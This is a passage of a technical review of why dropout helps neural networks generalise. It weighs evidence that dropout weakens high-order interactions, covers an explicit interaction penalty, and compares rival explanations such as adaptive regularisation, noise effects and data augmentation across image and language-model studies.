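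Lengerich and colleagues use their account to explain the common recommendation to use higher dropout rates in deeper layers. Early layers need interactions because they have to combine pixels or words into useful features, while later layers mainly add up evidence. The accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report for dropout at different positions only partly fit this explanation. In AlexNet, dropout before the third convolutional layer gave 67.5%, and dropout before each of the three later, fully connected layers gave 69.4%, 68.4% and 67.6%. In VGG-11, the corresponding figures were 60.9%, 58.1%, 57.6% and 60.9%, all below the 61.9% without dropout.

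### Early stopping

Early stopping means ending training before a network has fully fitted its training data, usually when its error on held-out data stops improving. To study how it combines with dropout, Lengerich and colleagues again generated 1,500 samples with 25 inputs, but used three targets with a real signal plus noise:

- sin(X₀) + cos(X₁), to represent single-variable effects;
- sin(X₀)cos(X₁), to represent a pair effect;
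- sin(X₀)cos(X₁)X₂, to represent a three-variable effect.

Networks with little or no dropout over-fitted heavily by relying on spurious high-order effects. All the networks tended to learn simple functions first, and dropout further delayed the learning of high-order effects. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that early stopping is "doubly effective" with dropout.

Lengerich and colleagues' rule for the effective learning rate shows how this could work. Suppose that an effect of order k approaches its final size at a rate proportional to (1−p)ᵏ, and that training stops when single-variable effects have reached 90% of their final size. At p = 0.5, pair effects will have reached 68%, three-variable effects 44% and four-variable effects 25%. Without dropout, effects of every order would reach 90% under this rule. In practice, networks learn simple functions first even without dropout, so early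 stopping already favours low orders. Lengerich and colleagues nevertheless say that early stopping does not specifically target interactions, since it cuts off whatever the network has yet to learn. Networks with different dropout rates still settled on different functions after longer training, so dropout does more than delay learning.

The targets are a poor test of how well the networks learn real interactions. Lengerich and colleagues describe the second target as having only pair effects, but cos(X₁) stays between 0.54 and 1 for inputs between −1 and 1, so the target is roughly 0.84 sin(X₀). Under functional ANOVA, this single-variable effect accounts for 97% of the target's variance and the pure pair effect for 3%. By the same calculation, a pair effect of X₀ and X₂ accounts for 97% of the third target's variance. Replacing cos(X₁) with sin(X₁), which averages zero, would have produced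 the intended pure interactions. The flaw does not affect the finding that low dropout rates led to spurious high-order effects, because none of the three targets contains such effects.

### Weight decay

Lengerich and colleagues also applied weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, to the pure-noise data. Strong weight decay reduced high-order effects modestly more than low-order ones. Matching dropout's selectivity took extremely strong weight decay, which made training unstable. With weight decay above about 0.2, the networks gave the same prediction for every input, though this threshold depends on the network and the training algorithm.

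A constant is the best possible prediction on pure noise, although Lengerich and colleagues treat the constant functions as a failure. The experiment shows that weight decay is less selective than dropout, since at high settings it removed effects of every order together. But the data had no real effects, so the experiment cannot show whether some weight-decay setting would remove spurious interactions and keep real effects. Running the same comparison on data with a known single-variable effect would answer that question.

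### Uncertainty estimates based on dropout

Some methods estimate uncertainty by leaving dropout on during prediction. If dropout disrupts large groups of interacting variables most, these methods will assign high uncertainty to predictions that depend on such groups, even when the network has learned those interactions well.

Lengerich and colleagues trained networks to predict the product of k independent variables, each 0 or 1. They used enough data for the networks to predict confidently for every k, and checked this by bootstrapping, which involves retraining a model on random resamples of its data and comparing the predictions. At a dropout rate of 0.25, predictions for one variable hardly changed, while those for a product of four became uncertain.

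The direction of the bias follows from the variance formula for rescaled dropout. For a product equal to 1, the formula gives variances of 0.33, 0.78, 1.37 and 2.16 for one to four variables at this rate. The variance for one variable is larger than the small change Lengerich and colleagues observed, so the formula does not describe their networks exactly. The formula has no term for the amount of training data, so collecting more data would not reduce this part of the variation. In the 2020 version of their study, Lengerich and colleagues cite a similar earlier objection that dropout-based uncertainty does not necessarily fall with more data.

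The bias could mislead people who use the estimates to decide which predictions to trust. For example, a medical network might have learned from thousands of cases that two drugs are dangerous together. Dropout would often hide one of the drugs, so the network would seem less certain about a patient taking both than about a patient with a single obvious risk factor. Explanations that use dropout to rank inputs by importance may also underrate inputs that matter only in combination.

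### Related measurements from other studies

Both groups experimented on networks that are small or old by 2026 standards. The three later studies below, of dropout and of interactions, are relevant to the results but do not directly repeat the measurements.

*Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) used information theory to study networks that learned simple logic gates. Information is synergistic if several variables provide it only together, and redundant if each provides it separately. As the dropout rate rose, redundancy increased in the hidden layers, as the duplication explanation would predict. Synergy from the inputs fell in networks that learned COPY gates, but not in those that learned XOR gates, where the answer depends on two inputs jointly. Dropout therefore seems to have removed only the joint information that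 the task did not need. This independent evidence is encouraging, but synergy is a different quantity from interaction strength, and a network that learns only XOR has few alternatives to using its inputs jointly.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) examined small networks solving three four-bit parity tasks at once. Dropout reduced the networks' effective number of features by up to half, with a sharp drop in narrow networks and a smaller one in wide networks. The paper proposes that dropout forces a network to store each feature in several units, leaving room for fewer features. The smaller effect in wide networks agrees with the pure-noise experiment, where wide networks were also more resistant to Activation Dropout, although the parity study counted features and did not measure interactions.

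Weakening interactions in a trained network without retraining it can change its predictions. *Do ResNets Route?* (2026) took pretrained ResNets and multiplied the output of their residual branches, the parts that shortcut connections bypass, by a factor below 1. Reducing the factor from 1 to 0.1 lowered the effective order of interactions in ResNet-18 from 5.0 to 1.1. The altered network chose the same class as the original for 94% of images at a factor of 0.95, 73% at 0.8 and 5% at 0.5. By contrast, a network trained with dropout can adjust its weights to the masks, which may be why AlexNet could lose three quarters of its interaction strength with almost no change in accuracy.

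## Adding a penalty on interactions to the training loss

If dropout reduces over-fitting by weakening interactions, weakening them directly should reduce it too. Zhang and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty, which they call the interaction loss, to the training loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ × interaction loss.

The weight λ sets how strongly training discourages interactions. The penalty was proposed as an improvement on dropout, partly because λ explicitly controls interaction strength. The dropout rate also changes interaction strength, but over a narrower range.

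### A penalty cheap enough for training

The ideal penalty is the average of |I(i,j)| over all pairs of units in a hidden layer, using zero as the baseline and treating the later layers as the game. Computing it during training would take far too much computation. A layer of 10,000 units has about 50 million pairs. With 500 sampled contexts per pair and four runs per context, each training example would need about 100 billion runs of the later layers at every step.

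Zhang and colleagues therefore test many pairs at once:

1. Draw two random sets of units, A and B, each containing 5% of the layer, with no unit in both.
2. Draw a rate at random between 0 and 1, and use it to sample a context S from the remaining units.
3. Run the later layers four times to obtain Δf(S,A,B), treating each of the two sets as a single unit.
4. Square the result, multiply it by λ and add it to the classification loss.

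Step 3 cancels the effects of single units, as well as effects among units of only A and S or only B and S. It leaves the sum of all group effects that involve at least one unit from A, at least one from B, and none outside A, B and S. Drawing the rate uniformly makes all context sizes about equally likely, as in the Shapley interaction index.

Testing pairs in bulk changes which interactions the penalty affects most. In a layer of 1,000 units, A and B contain 50 units each and form 2,500 pairs. Suppose units interact only in pairs, and these pair effects vary independently with mean m and variance v. Squaring each effect separately would give an average of m² + v per pair. Squaring their sum and dividing by the number of pairs gives an average of 2,500m² + v. Squaring the sum therefore penalizes a general tendency of units to reinforce each other, or to overlap, much more than equally strong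 interactions of mixed sign.

### Why it also punishes interactions that cancel

The ideal penalty averages Δf over contexts and then takes the absolute value. The replacement squares Δf in each context first. For a single pair,

average of Δf² = I(i,j)² + variance of Δf over contexts.

In the game f = 2x₁x₂ − 6x₁x₂x₃x₄, variables 1 and 2 have a Δf of 2 in three contexts and −4 in the fourth. Their Shapley interaction index is 0, so the ideal penalty is zero for this pair. The Shapley-weighted average of Δf² is 8, all of it from variance. If the coefficient is +4 instead of −6, the average is 14.7, of which 11.1 comes from the squared index and 3.6 from the variance.

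Zhang and colleagues derive the square from an argument about the sign of I(i,j). They assume that Δf is normally distributed around I(i,j) with variance σ². Training should push Δf down if I(i,j) is positive and up if it is negative, but one sampled context is not enough to establish the sign. Weighting the two directions by their probabilities gives, for small Δf, an average push of Δf × |I(i,j)|/σ². This is the gradient of a squared penalty, Δf² × |I(i,j)|/(2σ²). They then treat |I(i,j)|/(2σ²) as a constant, although it differs between pairs and is zero for a pair whose interactions cancel. As a result, the penalty also applies to pairs whose interactions cancel.

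This may well make it a better penalty, since interactions that cancel on average are still real dependencies. But it makes any gain in accuracy harder to interpret, because the gain could come from a lower I(i,j) or from a lower variance. A lower variance means that the network responds more steadily when some of its units are missing, which dropout also trains networks to do.

The penalty reduced interaction strength, as intended. In AlexNet on CIFAR-10, interaction strength fell from 21.73 without a penalty to 1.40 at λ = 50 and 0.23 at λ = 1,000 (all values ×10⁻⁷). In VGG-11, it fell from 9.26 to 0.08 and 0.01 at the same settings. Even at a dropout rate of 0.9, interaction strength was higher than with either penalty, at 3.93 in AlexNet and 2.69 in VGG-11.

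A network can also lower the penalty in other ways. For most networks the score f is the true class's output before the softmax, so halving all outputs cuts the penalty to a quarter. A network could also hold the true class's output nearly constant and lower the outputs of the wrong classes, which do not affect the penalty. Dividing the measured strengths by the output range corrects for the first of these but not the second. Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurement in VGG-11 with the classification loss as the score, which depends on the outputs of all classes, and the curves behaved similarly. This is some evidence that VGG-11 did not lower the penalty in the second way.

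### Batch normalisation

Dropout often works badly with batch normalisation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift*, trace the problem to a change in variance between training and testing. Suppose a unit's activation has mean 0 and variance 1. Dropout at p = 0.5 doubles the activation half the time and sets it to zero otherwise, so its variance during training is 2. The next batch-normalisation layer stores this variance. At test time the variance is back to 1, but the layer still divides by √2, so its output has a standard deviation of 0.71 instead of 1. Later layers then receive inputs on a different scale from those they were trained on.

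Computing the interaction loss also requires passing masked activations through the network, so it could cause the same mismatch. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using separate passes. The pass for the classification loss uses intact activations, and batch normalisation updates its stored averages as usual. The four masked passes use the stored averages without updating them, so masked activations never affect the averages the network uses at test time.

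The penalty improved accuracy in all three ResNet experiments, which use batch normalisation, while dropout lowered it in two. The penalty therefore seems compatible with batch normalisation. Letting the masked activations update the stored values in another run would show whether the separate passes are the reason for this compatibility.

The ResNets also used a different version of the penalty. Their score is the true-class probability, so a ResNet can lower the penalty by becoming more confident, whereas the other networks can lower theirs by shrinking their outputs. For stability, Zhang and colleagues sampled contexts containing more than 80% of the units. The masked runs therefore resemble dropout at a rate of 0.1 or 0.2 more closely than the rate of 0.5 used in the comparison networks.

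### Accuracy with dropout and with the penalty

The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The penalty column shows the best result among the weights tried, with the weight that produced it.

| Dataset | Network | Neither | Dropout | Best penalty | Weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 66.2 | 67.5 | 70.0 | 500 |
| | VGG-11 | 61.9 | 60.9 | 66.3 | 1,000 |
| | VGG-13 | 60.8 | 60.9 | 66.2 | 500 |
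| | VGG-16 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 64.9 | 500 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 48.8 | 47.4 | 52.2 | 0.01 |
| | ResNet-34 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 49.6 | 0.01 |
| | VGG-16 | 33.4 | 36.8 | 42.8 | 500 |
| | VGG-19 | 37.6 | 32.6 | 45.2 | 1,000 |
| CelebA | VGG-13 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 94.9 | 20 |
| | VGG-16 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 94.6 | 10 |
| | ResNet-18 | 92.7 | 92.1 | 93.1 | 0.003 |
| SST-2 | BERT | 76.3 | 77.1 | 78.0 | 1 |

The best penalty outperformed both dropout and training with neither method in all 12 cases. On average across the 11 image tasks, it raised accuracy by 3.9 points compared with using neither method, while dropout lowered it by 0.3 points.

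Too large a penalty weight can lower test accuracy. AlexNet fell from 70.0% at λ = 500 to 64.3% at λ = 1,000, below the 66.2% it reached without a penalty. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as under-fitting, which is plausible, but they report only test accuracy here, and confirming it would require evidence that training error rose. VGG-11 and VGG-19 did best at the largest weight tried, so their best weights may be higher.

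Accuracy did not closely follow interaction strength. AlexNet did badly with a strength of 0.23, while VGG-11 had its best result at 0.01. BERT reached 77.1% both with dropout and with a penalty of λ = 0.5, although its interactions were about 140 times weaker under the penalty.

### Is the comparison with dropout fair?

Zhang and colleagues trained on small subsets of the data, as in their dropout measurements, which favours any method against over-fitting. They used a tenth of CIFAR-10, SST-2 and Tiny ImageNet (with only ten of its categories), and 1% of CelebA. A VGG-16 trained on all of CIFAR-10 classifies about 90% of test images correctly, so the gain from 62.0% to 64.9% may not carry over to ordinary training.

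The main comparison is also uneven, because the penalty was tried at four or five weights on each image task, while dropout was tried only at a rate of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues compared the weights by test accuracy and mention no separate validation set for choosing between them. If five weights were equally good and their measured accuracies varied independently by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, the highest would overstate the true accuracy by about 1.2 points on average.

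Averaging over all the penalty weights removes this advantage and lowers the average gain on the image tasks from 3.9 points to 2.5. In every row of the table, the average accuracy is still higher than with dropout or with neither method, though only slightly for BERT and for VGG-13 on CelebA. Of the 52 penalised image classifiers, 51 did better than the same network without a penalty, which is too consistent to be explained by choosing the best weight.

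Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. Every penalty weight tried on a network is compared with the same unpenalised run, so if that run was unlucky, every weight would look good. The Tiny ImageNet accuracies move in steps of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 test images and a standard error of about 2.2 points for each accuracy. ResNet-18's gain of 3.4 points would then be 17 images, and VGG-19's gain of 7.6 points would be 38. BERT's lead over dropout would be eight sentences out of the usual 872. The CIFAR-10 gains are more convincing because the standard error of each accuracy there is about half a point.

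Dropout comes closer to the penalty when more rates and positions are tried. In AlexNet, dropout before the first fully connected layer reached 69.4%, 0.6 points below the best penalty. Moving dropout to a higher layer also raised VGG-19 from 32.6% to 37.0% and VGG-16 on CelebA from 92.4% to 94.0%. VGG-11 did not benefit from dropout at any rate or position tested, and its best penalty was 4.4 points better than no dropout. The penalty probably helped these networks on small training sets, but its lead over well-tuned dropout is smaller than the main table suggests.

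### Layer position and training time

The penalty worked much better in a low convolutional layer than in a high, fully connected one.

| Network and dataset | Neither | Penalty, high layer | Penalty, low layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 66.2 | 67.2 | 69.6 |
| VGG-13, CIFAR-10 | 60.8 | 61.4 | 66.2 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 62.0 | 62.6 | 64.9 |
| VGG-19, Tiny ImageNet | 37.6 | 37.4 | 45.2 |
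| VGG-16, CelebA | 93.7 | 93.9 | 94.6 |

In the high layer, the penalty changed accuracy by a point or less. One likely reason is that the game consists of all the layers after the chosen one, so a penalty in a low layer constrains most of the network, while one near the output constrains only the last few layers, which may already be close to adding up evidence. The penalty's weight may also matter, since a good weight for one layer may not suit another, and Zhang and colleagues do not state the weights used in this comparison.

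This result fits poorly with Lengerich and colleagues' view that early layers need interactions more than later ones do. Networks improved when the penalty discouraged interactions in everything from the middle of the convolutional layers onwards. But the layers before that point could still combine pixels freely, so the two accounts do not directly contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues found no clear rule about where to apply dropout, though the high layer was better in three of the five networks.

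On a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, training AlexNet took 23 minutes with the penalty and 11 with dropout. Training VGG-11 took 29 minutes with the penalty and 12 with dropout. The penalty takes longer because it runs the later layers four extra times at each step. Tuning is also slower, since trying five penalty weights on AlexNet takes nearly two hours, enough time to try ten dropout rates.

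### Penalties on interactions in later work

No one appears to have independently repeated the image experiments. Later work has mostly adapted the general idea. Deng and colleagues developed losses that target interactions at chosen context sizes, and *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) applies the pairwise index to the parts of an adversarial perturbation. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) adds a penalty to transformers that is zero only when each pixel draws on at most one of the model's internal components. This penalty uses a different notion of interaction, based on attention weights, and the paper only conjectures a link to higher-order effects.

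The closest independent test uses small networks and tabular data. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, takes two training examples, x and x̃, and swaps the value of one input variable i between them. The penalty is the average square of

Qᵢ = f(x) − f(x with x̃'s value of i) − f(x̃ with x's value of i) + f(x̃).

This is the same four-score difference as Δf, but between variable i and all the other variables together. Real values from a second example replace the fixed baseline. Qᵢ is zero for every variable and every pair of possible inputs only if the network is additive, meaning its output is a sum of single-variable effects.

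Di Cecco trained networks from ten random starting points on a dataset of 1,599 red wines. The average squared test error fell from 0.480 without a penalty to 0.454 at a penalty weight of λ = 3, and all ten networks improved at every weight tested between 0.3 and 3. Interactions shrank about tenfold. On 1,030 samples of concrete, only the smallest weight helped, in eight runs out of ten, and weights of 3 or more raised the error. Di Cecco attributes the larger benefit in an earlier set of three runs on the concrete data partly to luck. Some of the single-run gains on images could also be partly due to luck.

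The penalty did not help on the larger California Housing dataset, which covers 20,433 districts. Test error rose steadily with λ, from 0.370 to 0.470. Setting λ to 0.1 removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the error by only 0.008, so most of the interactions added little accuracy, but they were not causing over-fitting either. The size of the dataset may not be the only reason the penalty didn't help, since house prices depend on latitude and longitude jointly.

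Di Cecco also tested classifiers on two small medical datasets, with the penalty applied to the log odds. At λ = 1, cross-entropy fell from 0.565 to 0.482 for diabetes and from 0.642 to 0.354 for heart disease. Much of this drop could be due to the networks making less confident predictions. The area under the ROC curve is a better guide because rescaling the outputs does not affect it. It is the probability that a network ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. This area rose from 0.812 to 0.838 for diabetes and from 0.895 to 0.924 for heart disease, but these gains were no larger than the variation between runs. Models that cannot represent interactions did about as well, so these tasks may need few interactions.

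Di Cecco's results support the idea that penalizing interactions can reduce over-fitting when data are scarce. They do not show whether this works better than dropout, because he compared it mainly with additive models. He warns against choosing λ by accuracy alone if the aim is a simpler network. On California Housing, automatic tuning selected a λ of about 0.06, which recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the interactions return.

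## Is weakening interactions the reason dropout helps?

Penalising interactions can improve accuracy when data are scarce, but dropout might work in some other way. Zhang and colleagues conclude that dropout improves performance by weakening interactions. Lengerich and colleagues claim only that protection against spurious interactions is one of many reasons why large networks do well on new data.

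### What the causal claim requires

If dropout helps because it weakens interactions, four statements should hold:

1. Dropout weakens interactions in trained networks.
2. Among networks trained for the same task, those with weaker interactions generalise better.
3. Weakening interactions by other means brings a similar benefit.
4. Dropout stops helping if interactions are equally strong with and without it.

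There is good evidence that dropout weakens interactions. It did so between hidden units in image classifiers and between input variables in small networks trained on noise.

It is much less clear that networks with weaker interactions generalise better. The main evidence from Zhang and colleagues compares mislabelled images with ordinary ones within the same network. In VGG-11, dropout weakened interactions and lowered accuracy. By contrast, an AlexNet trained with the smallest interaction penalty had weaker interactions than one trained at a dropout rate of 0.9, and was 12 points more accurate.

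Other ways of weakening interactions have helped in some cases. The direct penalty raised accuracy in every network that Zhang and colleagues tried, and Di Cecco's version reduced test error on some small datasets. But Zhang and colleagues' penalty, like dropout, also makes a network's output change less when units are missing, which could be why both methods help.

None of these experiments varied dropout while keeping interactions at the same strength. An experiment could do this by adding a loss term that pushes a dropout network's interaction strength back up to that of a network trained without dropout. If the dropout network still generalised better, weaker interactions could not be the whole reason. The test has to fix a summary of the interactions, such as their average strength or the share of high-order effects, because fixing every group effect would also fix how the network's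 output changes under every mask, leaving dropout almost nothing to change.

### Adaptive regularisation

Linear models offer a simple case in which interactions stay fixed. The output is a sum of single-variable effects, so every interaction is zero. With rescaled dropout on the inputs, the average squared loss equals the ordinary loss plus

[p/(1−p)] × Σ wᵢ² × (average of xᵢ²),

where wᵢ is the weight of input i. Dropout therefore discourages large weights.

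If the inputs are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, dropout at rate p multiplies each fitted weight by 1−p. When the true weights are as large as the standard error of their estimates, a dropout rate of 0.5 halves the expected squared error in each weight. When they are three times that large, the same rate makes the error 2.5 times as large, and the best rate is 0.1.

The linear case shows that dropout can reduce over-fitting without weakening any interaction, so weakening interactions cannot be the only way it works. Dropout may help deep networks in additional ways.

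Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) analysed linear models in this way and described dropout as adaptive regularisation. The penalty is adaptive because it depends on the data, whereas weight decay treats all weights alike. In logistic regression, a linear model for two classes, the penalty is approximately

½ × [p/(1−p)] × Σ wᵢ² × (average of q(1−q)xᵢ²),

where q is the predicted probability of one class. For example, a word that appears in 1% of documents gets a fiftieth of the penalty of a word that appears in half of them, if the predictions are equally uncertain. Dropout thus leaves more room for rare but informative words.

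Adaptive regularisation and the interaction account both predict that the best dropout rate will fall as the number of training examples grows, the former because estimates of the weights become more accurate and the latter because spurious interactions become rarer. The two accounts differ for networks that can only add up single-variable effects. Adaptive regularisation predicts that dropout will still help these networks when data are scarce, while a pure interaction account predicts no benefit.

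### Explicit and implicit effects in deep networks

*The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020) extended the analysis to deep networks and separated two effects. The explicit effect is the change that dropout makes to the average training loss. The implicit effect comes from the random noise that dropout adds to each weight update.

To separate the effect of dropout's noise from its effect on the training objective, Wei and colleagues drew k dropout masks for each example instead of one and averaged the losses. This divides the variance of the noise by k without changing the objective. They trained LSTMs, networks that process text one word at a time, on two small text collections. As k increased, the networks predicted validation text less well. Adding artificial noise to the updates restored the performance of ordinary dropout, so part of dropout's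 benefit came from the noise.

The derivations by Zhang and colleagues and by Lengerich and colleagues do not explain this part of the benefit, because they concern averages over masks, which are the same whether each update uses one mask or 32. The noise could still affect interactions indirectly by changing which solution the network finds. Measuring interactions at different values of k would show whether it does.

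For the explicit effect, Wei and colleagues start from an approximation that is accurate when the disturbance from dropout is small. Dropout in one layer raises the average loss L by about

½ × [p/(1−p)] × Σ hᵢ² × ∂²L/∂hᵢ²,

where hᵢ is the activation of unit i. The formula has no terms for pairs of units, because dropout draws each unit's mask independently and those terms average to zero. Wei and colleagues simplify it further, keeping only a part that measures how sensitive the outputs are to each unit. This part gives more weight to outputs where a change would affect the loss most.

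They then replaced dropout with this penalty and a matching source of noise. The table shows the results on Penn Treebank, a collection of about 890,000 words and symbols. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower values are better.

| Training method | Best validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| No dropout | about 120 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 112.0 |
| Explicit penalty | 84.5 |
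| Explicit penalty and noise | 73.0 |
| Dropout | 73.8 |

The explicit penalty alone produced about three quarters of dropout's improvement, and the noise accounted for the rest. This is strong evidence that dropout helps these networks by making their predictions more stable.

The result is compatible with the interaction account, because penalising sensitivity to single units also discourages interactions. Changing any one unit in a product of k units by some proportion changes the whole product by the same proportion. The explicit penalty for squared loss is therefore k times as large as for a single-unit effect of the same size, which means twice as large for a pair and four times as large for a group of four. The exact calculation for rescaled dropout at p = 0.5 gives factors of 3 and 15. The approximation is much closer at p = 0.1, where it gives a penalty of 0.44 times the squared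 output for a group of four, compared with an exact value of 0.52.

The explicit penalty also favours redundancy. If ten identical units together produce the same effect as one, the penalty on that effect is a tenth as large. Copying units weakens the interactions between them, so the stability account also predicts the fall in interaction strength that Zhang and colleagues measured. That fall is therefore poor evidence for choosing between the two accounts.

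In Wei and colleagues' language models, dropout seems to help mainly by stabilising predictions that are plausible but uncertain. When they changed the penalty to treat every possible next word equally, the best perplexity was 108.8, hardly better than with a penalty on squared weights. The interaction loss has no such weighting by confidence in most of the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained, yet it improved their accuracy. The weighting may matter less for these networks, which chose among at most ten classes, than for a language model that chooses among thousands of words.

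The implicit effect depended on the amount of data. On WikiText-103, a collection of 103 million tokens (words or parts of words), dropout lowered the perplexity of a Transformer-XL language model from 29.5 to 23.4. Averaging over four masks gave 23.1, so the extra noise did not help. With a fifth of the data, averaging over four masks raised perplexity from 46.1 to 47.4.

### Data augmentation and Bayesian inference

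Konda and colleagues (2016) interpret dropout as data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the examples, such as a picture with part of it masked and its label unchanged. Masking a hidden unit can have a similar effect if some altered input would have produced the same activations.

This interpretation fits well with the interaction account, because a network that has to recognise a cat from many different incomplete pictures cannot rely on one large combination of patches. The two accounts differ on augmentation that removes no variables, such as mirroring an image. Mirroring may reduce over-fitting by supplying more varied examples, but the survival probability (1−p)ᵏ gives no reason to expect it to weaken interactions within large groups. If training on mirrored images weakened interactions as much as dropout did, weak interactions might be a general sign of better generalisation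 rather than the way dropout produces it.

Gal and Ghahramani (2016) connect dropout to Bayesian inference, which averages the predictions of many possible models, weighted by each model's probability. According to Zhang and colleagues, Gal and Ghahramani proved that dropout is equivalent to a Bayesian approximation in a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Averaging over models can reduce over-fitting because no single model determines the prediction.

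Dropout could approximate Bayesian inference and still weaken interactions, because a Bayesian approximation could also favour simple functions. The two accounts disagree most clearly about uncertainty. A Bayesian model's uncertainty about an interaction should fall as examples of it accumulate. In tests by Lengerich and colleagues, dropout-based estimates of uncertainty about high-order products stayed high despite ample data, but the Bayesian account could still be right about why dropout improves accuracy.

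### Dropout and under-fitting

Dropout can also help networks fit their training data better. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, trained small image classifiers on the 1.2 million training images in ImageNet. These networks under-fitted, so dropout throughout training made them worse. It reduced the accuracy of ViT-T, a small vision transformer, from 73.9% to 67.9%. Using dropout only at the start of training raised accuracy from 73.9% to 74.3% and lowered the final training loss from 3.443 to 3.394.

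Early dropout improved accuracy by 0.3 to 0.5 points in all five comparisons, which covered three architectures and two training recipes. Each result is an average of three runs, with a typical standard deviation of 0.14 points, so the gains are small but probably real. Trying three dropout rates may have made the gains look slightly larger.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to more consistent updates. Each update is based on a small batch of examples, so its direction may differ from that of an update based on the whole dataset. During roughly the first 1,000 updates, dropout brought these directions closer together. Over the first 1,500 updates of ViT-T, it reduced the average directional error by 14%. Later in training, dropout increased the error. Early dropout also stopped helping when the batch size rose to 8,192 images. This explanation predicts that result, because large batches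 already approximate the whole dataset well.

Interactions could be part of this process, because dropout shrinks the parts of an update that depend on many variables, and these may be the parts that differ most between batches. But after dropout is switched off, the network can learn high-order effects at the normal rate. If its final interactions were as strong as those of a network trained without dropout, its higher accuracy would have to come from something else, such as a better starting point for later training.

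For larger networks that over-fitted, Liu and colleagues instead delayed stochastic depth, a form of dropout that skips whole blocks of layers, until after the first 50 epochs. Compared with using it throughout, this raised accuracy from 81.6% to 82.3% in ViT-B and from 78.0% to 78.6% in Mixer-B. This result fits the interaction account fairly well, because the high-order effects associated with over-fitting grow late in training. However, stochastic depth removes blocks instead of individual units, so the formula for group survival does not apply directly.

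Batch normalisation creates a different problem, the variance shift that Li and colleagues identified. The interaction account does not predict the resulting loss of accuracy. A ResNet could have fewer spurious interactions and still perform worse if the harm from the variance shift outweighed the benefit. Recomputing the stored variances with dropout off would make it easier to see whether weaker interactions had helped.

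### Language models trained in a single pass

Developers of large language models have often stopped using dropout, because they have enough text to train on most of it only once. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used a dropout rate of 0.1, while papers on more recent open models such as LLaMA do not report using dropout.

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested this practice. They trained BERT on 10 billion tokens of web text, and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters on a large mixed collection of text. Models trained without dropout were better at predicting held-out text and at tests of grammar and question answering, and slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the larger Pythia model, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3.

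The interaction account predicts this result. With a single pass, the network has no repeated chances to memorise a combination of words that occurs by chance in one document. Dropout still slows the learning of real combinations, which are common in language. The result also agrees with Lengerich and colleagues' advice for large datasets.

The rival accounts also imply that dropout should help less when data is plentiful, since the model then has less need for a penalty on its weights or for altered examples. A more specific test would examine which of the model's predictions dropout makes worse. If dropout mainly hinders interactions, it should harm predictions that depend on many words together more than those that depend on one or two. Methods such as SPEX could identify these predictions from the effects of groups of words in held-out text.

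Dropout during only the first 35% of training also made the language models worse, which conflicts with the findings on images. Liu, Xu and colleagues consider a network under-fitting if it does better without dropout, so by their criterion early dropout should have helped. The Pythia models were also trained on batches of only 32 or 4 text sequences, and small-batch updates should benefit most from greater consistency. The benefit of early dropout may not extend to language models, or the dropout rate may have been unsuitable, since early dropout in ViT-T was sensitive to the rate.

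Liu, Bauer and Manning also tried to edit facts stored in the BERT models. With MEND, a method that changes a model's weights, edits succeeded more often in models trained without dropout. With ReFT, which changes internal activations, dropout made no significant difference. They suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which makes the fact harder to change. This would fit the idea that dropout weakens interactions between hidden units through duplication, but editing success is only indirect evidence of how many copies exist.

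### Language models trained on repeated data

Over-fitting becomes a concern again when developers run short of new text and train on the same data several times. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured how quickly repeated text loses value. In a second pass, each token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. With up to 20 training tokens per parameter, counting repeats, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after about four or five passes. With 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes.

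With the amount of unique text fixed, the best number of passes over it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. This fits the idea that larger models have more capacity to learn spurious interactions, but they can also memorise in other ways.

*One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) suggested using no dropout in the first pass over the training data and increasing the rate with each later pass. *No Train No Gain* (2023) found that layer dropping, which skips whole layers at random, prevented over-fitting over several passes but had no advantage in a single pass. The suggestion and the finding both fit the interaction account, but they also fit any other account in which dropout protects against over-fitting.

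Recent work on repeated data has paid more attention to weight decay. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that stronger weight decay always made single-pass training worse, but became useful as data grew scarcer relative to computing power. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the best weight decay was 1.6 for a model with 300 million parameters trained for 16 passes and 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion trained for 8 passes, compared with 0.1 in the starting recipe. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) improved results by applying weight decay to the weights that represent tokens and by rearranging the text into new sequences before each pass.

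These results show that regularisation becomes valuable again when data repeat. They do not show that weaker interactions are the reason, or how well dropout on hidden units would work. Chai and Xiong did test BPE-dropout, but this method randomly changes how words are split into tokens and does not drop hidden units. They found that it helped only under heavy repetition.

The interaction account makes a more distinctive prediction about dropout and weight decay. In the pure-noise experiment by Lengerich and colleagues, dropout weakened high-order effects much more selectively than weight decay did. If these effects cause most of the over-fitting when a network trains repeatedly on the same data, well-tuned dropout should outperform well-tuned weight decay, and its advantage should grow with the number of passes. If the two methods performed equally well but left interactions of very different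 strengths, weakening interactions would be a less convincing explanation of why dropout helps.
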